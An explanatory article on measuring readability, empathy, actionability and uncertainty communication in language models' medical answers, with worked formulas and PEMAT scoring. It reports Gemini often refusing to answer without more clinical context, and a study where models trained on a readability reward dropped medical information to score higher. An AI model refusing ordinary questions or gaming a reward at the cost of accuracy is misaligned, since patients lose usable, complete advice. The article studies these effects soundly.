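# Measuring readability, empathy, actionability and uncertainty communication in medical answers from language models

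## Six qualities that accuracy does not capture

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text and write answers in ordinary prose. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites survey evidence that one in six American adults consults a chatbot for health information at least once a month.

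Evaluators have mostly checked whether language models' medical answers are correct. But the person who asked may still be unable to read a correct answer, act on it, judge how certain it is, or fit it to what they care about. Researchers therefore also score readability, usefulness, actionability, empathy, uncertainty communication and alignment with patient values.

### Why exam scores became the usual measure

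The best-known test of medical language models, MedQA, takes its questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each question describes a patient, asks for something like a diagnosis or the next step in treatment, and offers a short list of answers. A computer can check the model's choice against the answer key, so no clinician has to mark anything. The medical AI researcher Qiao Jin cites this as a main attraction of the format. Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation at the University of California, Berkeley, says in an interview for Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that exams are the most available medical tests and are easy to download and run. Bang (2025) observes in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* that doctors also know what it means to pass a licensing exam.

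Exams take up a large share of the research. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, and 1,048 used data from real patients. Only 19 of the studies using real patient data were prospective randomised trials.

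Current models do very well on medical exams. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026. All of them cleared MedQA's 60% pass mark, and the best scored 94.7%. When the models had to write an answer without seeing the answer choices, average accuracy across three exam sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop is probably due to the wording of the questions, since "which of the following" makes less sense without the list. The written format is still closer to real use, because patients don't supply answer choices.

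Exam scores are also a weak guide to correctness in practice. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) matched each MedQA question to ten hospital cases that centered on the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the real cases. It scored 29% on cases matched to questions it had got right, so a correct exam answer was almost no help in predicting whether it would get the matching cases right. The models were old, GPT-4 often gave no response to the real notes, and a shared drug or diagnosis is a rough way to match cases. But a newer test found a similar gap. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that top models can score about 92 on medical exams and only 44.8% on BRIDGE, a set of tasks built from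 real clinical text.

Better multiple-choice exams would narrow that gap, but they still would not measure how a model words its answers, because the model only picks an option and writes nothing for a patient to read.

### One question, two answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "I take lisinopril for blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain?" Ibuprofen is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug, a type of painkiller that can weaken lisinopril's effect and, when taken with it, can harm the kidneys. Here are two example answers.

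Answer A: "Concomitant administration of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs may attenuate antihypertensive efficacy and precipitate renal impairment. Consultation with a physician is advisable."

Answer B: "Ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure and may harm your kidneys when you take it with lisinopril. Try acetaminophen first, and follow the dose on the label. Ask your pharmacist before you take ibuprofen."

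Both answers give the same main warning, so an examiner who looked only for that warning would have to give them equal marks. The six qualities cover what that examiner would miss.

| Quality | Meaning | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | How easily people can read and understand a text | Usually a formula based on the length of words and sentences |
| Usefulness | How far an answer helps this person with this question | The person who asked |
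| Actionability | How well readers can tell from an answer what to do next | An expert with a checklist or, more strictly, what readers go on to do |
| Empathy | Expressed empathy: words that recognise and respond to the person's feelings or situation. Perceived empathy: the empathy a reader says they find | A trained rater for expressed empathy, the reader for perceived empathy |
| Uncertainty communication | How an answer conveys what is unknown, how likely outcomes are, and how far people can rely on it | The outcome, for whether the stated confidence was right; the reader, for what came across |
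| Alignment with patient values | How well an answer fits what a particular patient wants from care and which trade-offs they accept | That patient |

The specimens differ most in readability. Few patients would get through "attenuate antihypertensive efficacy", while B uses mostly everyday words. Understandability is a closely related quality, defined as how well readers of varied backgrounds can process a text and explain its main message. A text can be readable without being understandable, since one written in short words may still make its main point hard to find.

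B is also much easier to act on. It names a painkiller to try, tells the reader to follow the label, and says whom to ask before taking ibuprofen. A gives one piece of advice and doesn't say whether the reader can take a tablet in the meantime. Most people with a sore back would probably find B more useful, although a pharmacy student might prefer A. Someone who has already tried acetaminophen without relief would get little from B.

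The two answers are closer on empathy. Neither acknowledges that the person is in pain, so a rater looking for expressed empathy would score both very low. Readers might still find B warmer because it addresses them as "you", and that impression counts as perceived empathy.

Both answers hedge with words such as "may" and "can", but neither indicates how likely kidney damage is, or whether two tablets carry the same risk as a month of daily use. A full test of uncertainty communication would also measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often statements prove right, which requires many answers. Patients also differ in their values. One would accept a small risk to work tomorrow, and another would put up with the pain to protect their kidneys. B's advice to try acetaminophen first suits the second patient better, but neither answer prompts the person to say which they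 prefer. B is far ahead on the qualities that are easiest to count, but not obviously ahead on the rest.

Real chatbots show the same unevenness. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* compared five chatbots on painful nerve damage from diabetes and found that their ranking changed across measures. ChatGPT and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, both wrote less complex text on several indices, but ChatGPT generally scored higher on content and Doubao tended to score lower. The editorial *Generative AI and large language models in medicine* describes a study by Wang and colleagues of answers about heart failure, in which overall content quality was good but median actionability was 20%. The most complete set of answers was also among the hardest to read.

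### Properties of a text and effects on a reader

A formula can score the readability of answer A, and a trained rater can check it for expressions of empathy, without involving patients. These scores describe the text. Measuring whether patients understand the answer, trust it or change what they do because of it requires testing it with readers.

Scoring text costs far less than measuring how answers affect readers, so most evaluations only score the text. Some papers state this limit explicitly. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis health advice* scored five chatbots on 61 questions for safety, accuracy, empathy and readability, and states that it did not assess comprehension, behaviour or clinical outcomes.

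The experiment by Bean and colleagues shows how much can get lost between text and reader. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be involved and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

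Part of the loss arose because people left out symptoms when they described the problem. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of the conversations, so many participants were shown a correct suggestion but left it out of their final answer. The three models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are well behind today's, and newer ones may draw out symptoms better. The tested models' MedQA scores on matching topics were largely uncorrelated with how people fared when using them, so exam scores would not have revealed the problem.

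### Rating scales and who fills them in

When no formula exists for a quality, evaluators usually ask people to rate it. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies that did this in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* and found that the five-point scale was the most common format. A rater might score an answer's clarity from 1 (very unclear) to 5 (very clear). These scores can be less precise than they look, because unless someone has written down what separates a 3 from a 4, each rater has to decide alone. Several of the studies reported this difficulty. Evaluators can address it by writing a rubric (a list of criteria with points) in advance, or by using a shared framework such as QUEST, which *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* sets out.

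The choice of rater matters as much as the scale. In 51 of the 71 studies, all the raters came from a single clinical specialty, and panels generally had five members or fewer. Clinicians are the right people to judge whether the warning about kidneys is correct, but in some studies they also rated comprehensibility and empathy, which lay raters (people without clinical training, who may or may not be patients) are better placed to judge. *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* matched raters to dimensions more carefully. Before asking caregivers to rate chatbot answers, the researchers removed every dimension that needs medical expertise to judge, such as agreement with clinical guidelines.

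### Construct validity

A score has construct validity if it measures the quality it is named after. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 for qualities like intelligence and depression, which nobody can measure directly. Readability and empathy can't be measured directly either. Studies can also use the same name for different qualities. Yang and colleagues had to file scores called "usefulness" under relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on how each study had defined the word.

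Alaa and colleagues explain the kinds of evidence that support a claim of validity, and they carry over readily to a score for actionability:

- Content: the items should cover the whole quality. A checklist that asks whether an answer names an action, but never whether it says when to seek urgent help, leaves out a part that matters.
- Criterion: the score should predict something outside the test. People who read high-scoring answers should more often take the right next step.
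- Convergent: the score should agree with other measures of actionability.
- Discriminant: it should not merely track a different quality, such as length or a friendly tone.

Evaluators can easily neglect discriminant evidence, which shows whether ratings measure different qualities, because a form with ten headings appears to collect ten separate judgements. In a pilot with 40 caregivers, *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* found that several dimensions were correlated strongly enough to be partly redundant. Trust overlapped with credibility, and formatting with readability. An evaluator who reports both scores in such a pair may be counting the same opinion twice.

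### Agreement between raters

If two raters give the same answer very different scores, the result depends on who rated it. Inter-rater agreement is how closely independent raters score the same answers, beyond what chance would give. It corrects for chance because two people flipping coins would agree about half the time.

For categories such as yes and no, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

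κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each decide whether 100 answers give a clear next step.

| | Rater 2: yes | Rater 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: yes | 40 | 20 |
| Rater 1: no | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 answers, so observed agreement is 0.70. Rater 1 says yes 60% of the time and Rater 2 says yes 50% of the time. By chance alone, both would say yes in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of cases and no in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so expected agreement is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Bang reports a kappa of 0.82 between two reviewers in a trial run of choosing papers for a systematic review, a task with written inclusion rules.

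Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* that kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree, if almost every answer falls into one category. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 answers. Both say yes to 90 and no to 2, and they disagree on the other 8, with each rater saying yes to four of them. They agree 92% of the time, but chance agreement is about 89%, so kappa is only 0.29. Readers of such a study therefore need the raw agreement as well as kappa.

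For numerical scores, evaluators often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. If the ICC for a single rater is 0.40, the other 60% of the variation comes from the raters and noise. Averaging scores partly cancels the raters' individual quirks, so the mean score of five such raters has an ICC of about 0.77 under the standard formula. Both figures describe the same panel, so researchers should specify whether an ICC applies to a single rater or to the mean score.

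High agreement does not make a score valid. Five physicians could all rate an answer as clear because they read that kind of sentence every day, even if a patient with a sore back would still not know from it whether to take the ibuprofen.

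## Readability formulas and other scores computed from the text

Readability formulas need no raters. A program counts features of a text, such as words, sentences and syllables, and converts the counts into a score, usually a US school grade. A given program always gives the same text the same score, and it costs almost nothing to run. Validity is harder to establish, because a formula can measure word length exactly without measuring how easily a patient reads the words.

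### The Flesch-Kincaid grade

The best-known formula is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which Peter Kincaid and colleagues derived in 1975 for enlisted personnel in the US Navy:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A score of 8 means that an American eighth-grader, aged about 13, should be able to read the text. Longer sentences and longer words raise the score. Here are the counts for the two example answers about ibuprofen.

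| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 20 | 34 |
| Sentences | 2 | 3 |
| Syllables | 61 | 55 |
| Words per sentence | 10.0 | 11.3 |
| Syllables per word | 3.05 | 1.62 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 24.3 | 7.9 |

For A, the sum is 3.9 + 36.0 − 15.6 = 24.3. For B, it is 4.4 + 19.1 − 15.6 = 7.9. Taken literally, grade 24 would mean twelve years of study after high school. A's sentences are slightly shorter than B's, so the whole gap comes from word length.

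B is easier to read than its grade suggests. It mentions ibuprofen twice, and lisinopril and acetaminophen once each, and these four words account for 18 of its 55 syllables. If each had only one syllable, B would score about grade 3. The person who asked the question used the words "lisinopril" and "ibuprofen", so those names are unlikely to give them trouble. Removing the drug names would improve the score but make the advice useless.

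### What other formulas count

The Gunning Fog index replaces syllables per word with the share of complex words, normally those with three or more syllables:

index = 0.4 × (words ÷ sentences + 100 × complex words ÷ words)

Twelve of A's 20 words are complex, so it scores 0.4 × (10 + 60) = 28. B has five complex words out of 34 and scores 10.4. SMOG (the Simple Measure of Gobbledygook), another formula common in health research, also counts words of three or more syllables.

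The Dale-Chall formula combines sentence length with the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar to American fourth-graders. It counts "renal" as difficult because the word isn't on the list. Flesch-Kincaid and Gunning Fog judge words by their syllables, so they treat "renal" and "kidneys", which have two each, as equally easy.

The choice of formula can reverse the result of a comparison. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) compared biomedical abstracts simplified by two language models with versions by human experts. The models' versions were easier on Flesch-Kincaid, at about grade 11.8 for Mistral and 11.5 for Qwen against 12.7 for the humans, but harder on Dale-Chall, scoring 12.3 and 12.4 against 9.4.

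Formulas can also disagree about whether a single text meets a grade-level limit. *Readability Assessment of Online Patient Education Materials on Atrial Fibrillation* reports that WebMD's material on this heart rhythm disorder scored grade 5 to 6 on the New Dale-Chall formula, 6.3 on Flesch-Kincaid, 8.4 on Gunning Fog and 9.8 on SMOG.

*The Readability Study* (Mac, Ayre and colleagues, 2024) reports that scores from the same formula vary substantially between online calculators, and that Flesch-Kincaid can come out two or three grades too low. Lists are one likely cause. If a chatbot set out B as bullet points without full stops, a program that looks for full stops would count all 34 words as one sentence and put B at about grade 17. Since chatbots often answer in bullet points, evaluators should report which program they used and how it handled lists.

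### Where the sixth-grade target comes from

Studies of health information often compare readability scores with a sixth-grade limit, which they credit to the American Medical Association. *Readability and Health Literacy Scores for ChatGPT-Generated Dermatology Public Education Materials* gives the usual reasoning for this limit, which is that American adults read at an eighth-grade level on average, and that 402 people enrolled in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, averaged fifth grade in one study.

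*Communicating with Patients Who Have Limited Literacy Skills*, an influential early report by the National Work Group on Literacy and Health (1998), gives similar figures. The group, which the US National Cancer Institute helped to set up, recommended a fifth-grade reading level for most health materials but warned that even this would be too hard for up to a quarter of the population.

These targets therefore came from surveys of how well people read, not from experiments showing that patients do better with sixth-grade text than with eighth-grade text. The National Work Group said that nobody knew whether simpler materials improved health. A person's reading grade and a text's grade also measure different things. Most reading tests in clinics ask patients to read words aloud, whereas a formula counts syllables and sentences, so a patient who reads at a fifth-grade level may still struggle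 with a text that scores grade 5.

Health agencies recommend different limits. According to Mac and colleagues, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality recommends grade 5 to 6 or below for adults with low health literacy, Britain's National Health Service recommends grades 6 to 9, and two Australian state health departments recommend grade 8. They found no clear evidence for the choice of threshold, and in their randomised trial, lowering the grade alone did not improve readers' knowledge. B, at grade 7.9, would meet the British and Australian recommendations but not the American one.

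### Answers from physicians and from models

In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (April 2026), Barone, Di Serio and colleagues applied readability formulas, automatic measures of tone and human ratings to the same sets of answers, so readers can check whether the measures agree.

The researchers took 50 questions from each of two collections. MedQuAD contains questions and answers from websites of the US National Institutes of Health, and the researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of reading levels. iCliniq contains patients' questions to an online consultation service, with replies from licensed physicians. The researchers chose ten of these questions at each of five levels of urgency. They describe both sets of reference answers as physicians' answers, although the MedQuAD answers are official web text, not replies to a particular patient.

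The five models were Mixtral, Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of them now behind the current generation. The researchers used three prompts:

- The base prompt asked for an answer in a formal, scientific tone.
- The "empathy prompt" asked for simple language, short sentences and common words.
- The rephrase prompt supplied the physician's answer and asked for a clearer version with the same meaning and a supportive tone.

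Gemini often refused to answer without more clinical context, so it took part only in the rewriting.

Despite its name, the "empathy prompt" does not mention feelings, and it explicitly asks for lower Flesch-Kincaid and Fog scores. Comparing it with the base prompt therefore shows what happens when a model switches from formal to plain language on request. These are the average Flesch-Kincaid grades on MedQuAD, where the reference answers averaged 11.5. Claude's second and third figures are calculated from the differences that Barone and colleagues report.

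| Model | Base prompt | "Empathy" prompt | Rewriting the physician's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 12.9 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 13.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5 | 16.9 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.3 | 11.3 | 13.2 |

With the base prompt, GPT-5 and Claude wrote significantly harder text than the physicians, while Mixtral and Med-PaLM 2 did not differ significantly from them. GPT-5's text was also harder than the physicians' on iCliniq (grade 17.6 versus 12.5), but some of the differences reported for that collection don't match the reported averages. GPT-5's score dropped almost seven grades when the prompt asked for plain language, so its high base score mostly reflects the instruction to be formal. No model came close to a sixth-grade reading level under any prompt.

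Barone and colleagues conclude that rewriting consistently improves readability. However, they mainly compare each rewrite with the same model's base answer, which favors the rewrites because the base prompt asked for formal prose. The gains over the original MedQuAD text were small: 0.3 of a grade for Mixtral, 0.9 for Med-PaLM 2 and 1.2 for GPT-5. Claude's rewrites were 1.8 grades harder than the originals.

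The researchers also checked whether the answers kept the physicians' meaning. They represented the content of each text as a vector and measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Rewrites scored 0.85 to 0.92 on MedQuAD, while base answers from Mixtral, Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-5 scored about 0.8. Rewrites score higher because they start from the physician's text. The researchers acknowledge that this measure can miss a wrong dose or an omitted drug.

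#### Automatic measures of tone

To measure tone, Barone and colleagues used two existing classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories). One labels sentiment on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. It labelled 37% of the MedQuAD reference answers very negative, compared with 6% of the physicians' replies on iCliniq. On MedQuAD, the "empathy" prompt lowered the share of answers labelled very negative from 40% to 22% for GPT-5 and from 43% to 24% for Mixtral. But the classifier also labelled 82% of Claude's base answers very negative. The researchers attributed this to the answers' cautious, hedged wording, so a very negative label evidently doesn't mean that an answer is cold or unkind.

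The other classifier detects 28 emotions, including "caring". Caring was the dominant emotion in 7.8% of the MedQuAD reference answers and in 76.5% of the rewrites by Mixtral and Med-PaLM 2. On iCliniq, it was dominant in 33% of the physicians' replies and 92% of GPT-5's base answers. The 92% figure is suspicious because the base prompt asked for formal, third-person writing. The classifier may be responding to health advice in general rather than to words that recognise the patient's feelings. The researchers accept that both classifiers, which are general-purpose tools, may misread medical language.

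#### What patients and experts thought

Medical professionals rated the answers for accuracy, style and precision. Patients rated how easy the answers were to understand, how much they would trust them and how supportive they sounded. Both groups used a five-point scale and did not know who or what had written each answer. Some of the MedQuAD results appear below beside the Flesch-Kincaid grades.

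| Answer | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Easy to understand (patients) | Trust (patients) | Accuracy (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 11.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Mixtral, base | 12.9 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5, base | 16.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5, "empathy" prompt | 10.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5, rewrite | 10.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude, rewrite | 13.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The formula predicts the patients' ratings poorly. Patients found the physicians' MedQuAD text the hardest to understand, although it scored more than five grades easier than GPT-5's base answers. They gave Claude's rewrites, which scored at grade 13, the highest rating for ease in the table. On iCliniq, the physicians' replies scored a grade harder than the MedQuAD text, yet patients rated them 4.7 for ease. Something other than word and sentence length clearly affected these ratings.

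The patients' trust ratings did not match the experts' accuracy ratings either. On iCliniq, patients gave GPT-5's rewrites 4.95 for trust, while experts gave them an average of 3.0 for accuracy. Claude's answers to the "empathy" prompt received 4.75 for trust and 1.5 for accuracy.

The expert scores should be interpreted with caution. Barone and colleagues do not state how many experts took part, but the spread of the scores is consistent with a panel of two. On iCliniq, all four models' rewrites have a mean accuracy of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 2.83, which is what one score of 1 and one score of 5 would produce. If so, the experts completely disagreed over whether the rewrites were accurate, which the average of 3 does not show.

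### Do formulas match readers' judgements?

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) tested eight readability formulas on 60 summaries of ten scientific papers. Experts wrote some of the summaries, and the older model GPT-3 wrote others. Readers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for reading ease. The researchers measured how closely each formula's scores followed the average ratings using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none.

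| Measure | Correlation with readers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.21 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.16 |
| Spache | 0.13 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 |
| Five language models | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. That share is about 3% for Flesch-Kincaid and about 31% for Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the language models. The researchers had asked the models to judge how much background knowledge each text required and told them not to use readability formulas.

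One summary shows why the results differ. It describes a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome and explains that this is a very serious lung disease. Readers gave it 4.05 out of 5, and the five models gave it 4 or 4.5. Flesch-Kincaid put it at grade 13.9, because the formula counts the long words in the disease's name but doesn't measure whether the text explains them.

The test has limits for anyone evaluating medical answers. The texts were science summaries, not replies to patients, and 60 is a small sample. Cachola and colleagues also tried three prompts on these same summaries and reported the best one, which probably overstates the models' performance a little. Most importantly, the readers rated how easy the text seemed, but nobody tested what they had understood, and a reader can find a text easy while misunderstanding it.

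Readability formulas did better in a broader comparison by Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), *Readability Reconsidered*, which tested 15 traditional measures and six that use language models on five sets of English texts. The Flesch grade formula had a Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, of only 0.15 on summaries of scientific papers but 0.58 on human-written explanations for elementary, high-school and graduate readers. A formula can distinguish an explanation for children from one for graduate students, but it is less reliable when the texts are closer in difficulty, as they usually are when evaluators compare two chatbots.

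Five of the six model-based measures did better on average than any traditional one. The sixth, a model trained specifically to score readability, ranked last of all the measures. Belem and colleagues also examined the reasons people gave for their judgements of 90 explanations. People mentioned wording most often, which supports counting difficult words. But they also mentioned helpful examples and analogies, which no formula counts, especially when they judged a text suitable for elementary school.

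### How to lower a score without helping the reader

A formula depends on a few counts, so a writer or a model can change the score without changing how difficult the text is. Replacing the long words in answer A with medical shorthand gives "NSAIDs may blunt BP meds and cause AKI. See a doctor." AKI stands for acute kidney injury. This version has 11 words, two sentences and 16 syllables, if "NSAIDs" counts as two syllables and the other abbreviations are read letter by letter. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 3.7, down from 24.3, but a patient who couldn't follow the original probably couldn't follow this version either.

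Cachola and colleagues found that, in real texts, Flesch-Kincaid gives easier scores to texts with acronyms. A medical abstract full of terms such as "GCDC" and "SPE" scored grade 10, while a children's article about wind power scored above grade 16. Across ten collections of summaries, Flesch-Kincaid ranked computer science abstracts second most readable, while the language model ranked them least readable.

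Padding the end of B with "I hope this helps. Take care." also lowers its grade, from 7.9 to 5.5, because the two new sentences are short and contain only one-syllable words. B now meets the sixth-grade target, though its medical advice is unchanged. Jumbling the words within each sentence would leave the score the same, and so would changing "take" to "skip", since both have one syllable.

### When readability becomes a training reward

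Training favours whatever raises the reward, so a model rewarded with a readability formula's scores might learn to write medical advice in acronyms, which few people would do deliberately to improve a score. *REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to the content of answers when readability is the goal.

One study collected 533 questions and reference answers from 27 public health resources, which nursing and public health experts then reviewed. The questions ask for advice, facts, definitions or reasons, such as how to quit smoking or why people call high blood pressure a silent killer. Each answer received a Flesch-Kincaid grade and a medical-term score, which is the percentage of its words that appear in a list of 2,058 terms from a Harvard medical dictionary. The medical-term score can catch short technical words that a syllable count would miss, but it also counts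 terms that the answer explains clearly.

Qiu and colleagues devised a proxy multiple-choice test to check whether answers still contained the right information. GPT-4.1 wrote a multiple-choice question from each reference answer, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, had to choose the correct option using the answer under evaluation as its source. If that answer had left out the relevant fact, the smaller model should fail. The researchers revised questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer without the text.

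This test measures whether the information is present, not whether a patient could find it. GPT-4o-mini has no difficulty with "attenuate antihypertensive efficacy", so answer A might score as well as B.

When asked to write at grade 6 and avoid medical terms, 18 of 25 models wrote below grade 6 on questions asking for advice, some of them near grade 3, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote at about grade 9. In a separate test, four models received targets of grades 6, 9, 12 and 15. They generally wrote harder text when the target was higher, but fell short of the target, with the largest gaps at the highest levels.

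Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models with this reward:

reward = −(α × |grade − 6| + β × medical-term score + γ × triviality)

The reward is highest when the answer is at grade 6 and contains no medical terms. Triviality is 1 for an empty or pointless answer and 0 otherwise, and α, β and γ are the weights of the reward's components. During training, the model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour those with higher rewards than the rest. In the researchers' own variant, a poor score counts more against the parts of an answer that contain medical terms.

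The table shows results for that variant on the advice questions, where simpler wording should help patients most.

| Model | | Grade | Medical terms | Proxy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 7.6 | 4.1% | 72.3% |
| | After | 5.4 | 1.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Before | 7.9 | 3.3% | 85.5% |
| | After | 5.3 | 0.9% | 75.5% |

There were about 159 advice questions, so Llama answered 12 fewer correctly and Qwen 16 fewer. Accuracy fell less on some other types of question, such as definitions, where Qwen's dropped from 92.5% to 91.0%.

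In one case, the original model listed several classes of cholesterol drug. After training, it named statins and merged the other classes into one vague sentence. Dropping the other drug names improves both parts of the readability score, and the reward didn't penalize the missing information. A reward that also included accuracy might have limited this loss of information.

Prompting a model to simplify can also lose information, even without training. When Qwen was asked for plain language, its accuracy on advice questions fell to 69.8%, lower than after training, and its answers dropped to grade 3.6. Llama's accuracy barely changed with the same request. The trade-off between readability and accuracy therefore seems to depend on the model and on how far it simplifies. Evaluators who report a drop in grade level should also report how the content changed.

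### Proposals for a human-centred score

Some researchers want to replace the formulas with a broader measure. İlgen and Hattab (2025), in *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation*, propose a Human-Centered Readability Score with five parts: clarity, trustworthiness, appropriate tone, cultural relevance and actionability. Each part combines features that a program can count with ratings from people. For actionability, the formula is:

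score = λ₁ × directive language + λ₂ × step-by-step instructions + λ₃ × details of time, place or person + μ × human rating

The weights λ and μ set how much each part counts towards the score. İlgen and Hattab plan to choose them by comparing scores with users' judgements, but have not yet done so. They describe the lack of empirical validation as a key limitation, and the score is not yet ready for use.

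The human ratings should make the score harder to game, but the automatic parts have familiar weaknesses. A program that looks for commands would give credit for "seek care if needed", which İlgen and Hattab use as an example of unhelpful advice. The proposal also stretches the word "readability" to cover qualities that can move in opposite directions. A warm, trustworthy answer that is hard to read might get a middling total, and reporting the five parts separately would show why.

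### Formulas as a cheap screen

Formulas are still useful for a limited job. They cost almost nothing to run, give repeatable results and need less time and computing power per text than language models, so they can be applied to every answer a chatbot produces. They are good at finding extreme cases, such as answer A, whose score of 24 is enough to flag it as too hard without testing it on patients. They can also show when a model's style has shifted. If a chatbot's average answer rises from grade 10 to grade 17 after an update, its developers should find out why.

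A high score is a reason to look at an answer, but evaluators also need to check a sample of low-scoring answers by hand, because a low score doesn't prove that patients can read them. The acronym version of A, for example, would pass any grade limit in use. It also helps to use two formulas that count different things. Cachola and colleagues recommend Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau, which uses letters instead of syllables, and advise researchers to stop using Flesch-Kincaid for plain-language summaries. Evaluators who keep Flesch-Kincaid to compare results with older studies can calculate it again, counting each drug name as one syllable. This lowers B from grade 7.9 to about grade 3, so there is no reason to rewrite it.

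## Expert checklists for understandability and actionability

Readability formulas don't measure whether an answer gives the reader anything to do. To judge that, evaluators often give clinicians a checklist called the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT). The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) paid for its development. Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach designed it to help health professionals and librarians choose among leaflets and videos for patients, and they explain how to use it in *The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) and User's Guide* (2013).

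The version for printed material, PEMAT-P, has 17 items on understandability and seven on actionability, and it gives each quality its own score. The understandability items cover matters such as everyday language, logical order, headings and pictures. A rater answers "agree" (1 point) or "disagree" (0 points) to each item, and some items also allow "not applicable". The formula leaves those out:

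score = 100 × items marked "agree" ÷ (items marked "agree" + items marked "disagree")

A leaflet with 12 items marked "agree", three marked "disagree" and one marked "not applicable" scores 12 ÷ 15, or 80%. Raters should mark "agree" only if the material has the feature nearly all the time, and "disagree" if they see an obvious missed opportunity to use it.

### Scoring the ibuprofen answers

These are the seven actionability items, with scores for the two example answers about ibuprofen.

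| Item | What the rater checks | "Not applicable" allowed? | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Clearly identifies at least one action | No | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | Addresses the reader directly when describing actions | No | 0 | 1 |
| 22 | Breaks any action into manageable, explicit steps | No | 0 | 1 |
| 23 | Provides a tool, such as a checklist, whenever one could help | No | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | Shows how to do any calculations | Yes | N/A | N/A |
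| 25 | Explains how to use any charts, tables or diagrams to take action | Yes | N/A | N/A |
| 26 | Uses visual aids whenever they could make the instructions easier to follow | No | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 1 of 5 = 20% | 3 of 5 = 60% |

A gets its only point for recommending a physician. B gets its three points for its wording, although item 22 is debatable. Shoemaker and colleagues tell raters to reject bare goals such as "eat less salt". B is more specific than that, but a strict rater might still withhold the point because readers have to work out how many tablets to take, which would lower B's score to 40%.

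Items 23 and 26 depend on the rater's imagination, because the guide tells raters to disagree if they can think of a helpful tool or picture that the material lacks. B could have included a checklist of cold remedies that contain similar drugs, or a photo of a medicine label with the dose circled. A rater who thought neither would help could agree with both items and give B 100%. Raters who follow the guide could therefore score B anywhere from 40% to 100%.

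B scores 78% on understandability (seven of nine applicable items) and A scores 56% (five of nine). The items on sections, headings and summaries don't apply because both answers are short. A loses points for its vocabulary, and few patients could follow it, but it still earns more than half the points because it gets the same credit as B for using the active voice, staying on topic and requiring no arithmetic.

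### How one item can change a fail to a pass

Many studies treat 70% as the pass mark, so B fails at 60%. If a rater thinks it is unfair to expect pictures from a text-only chatbot and marks item 26 "not applicable", the same answer scores three out of four, or 75%, and passes.

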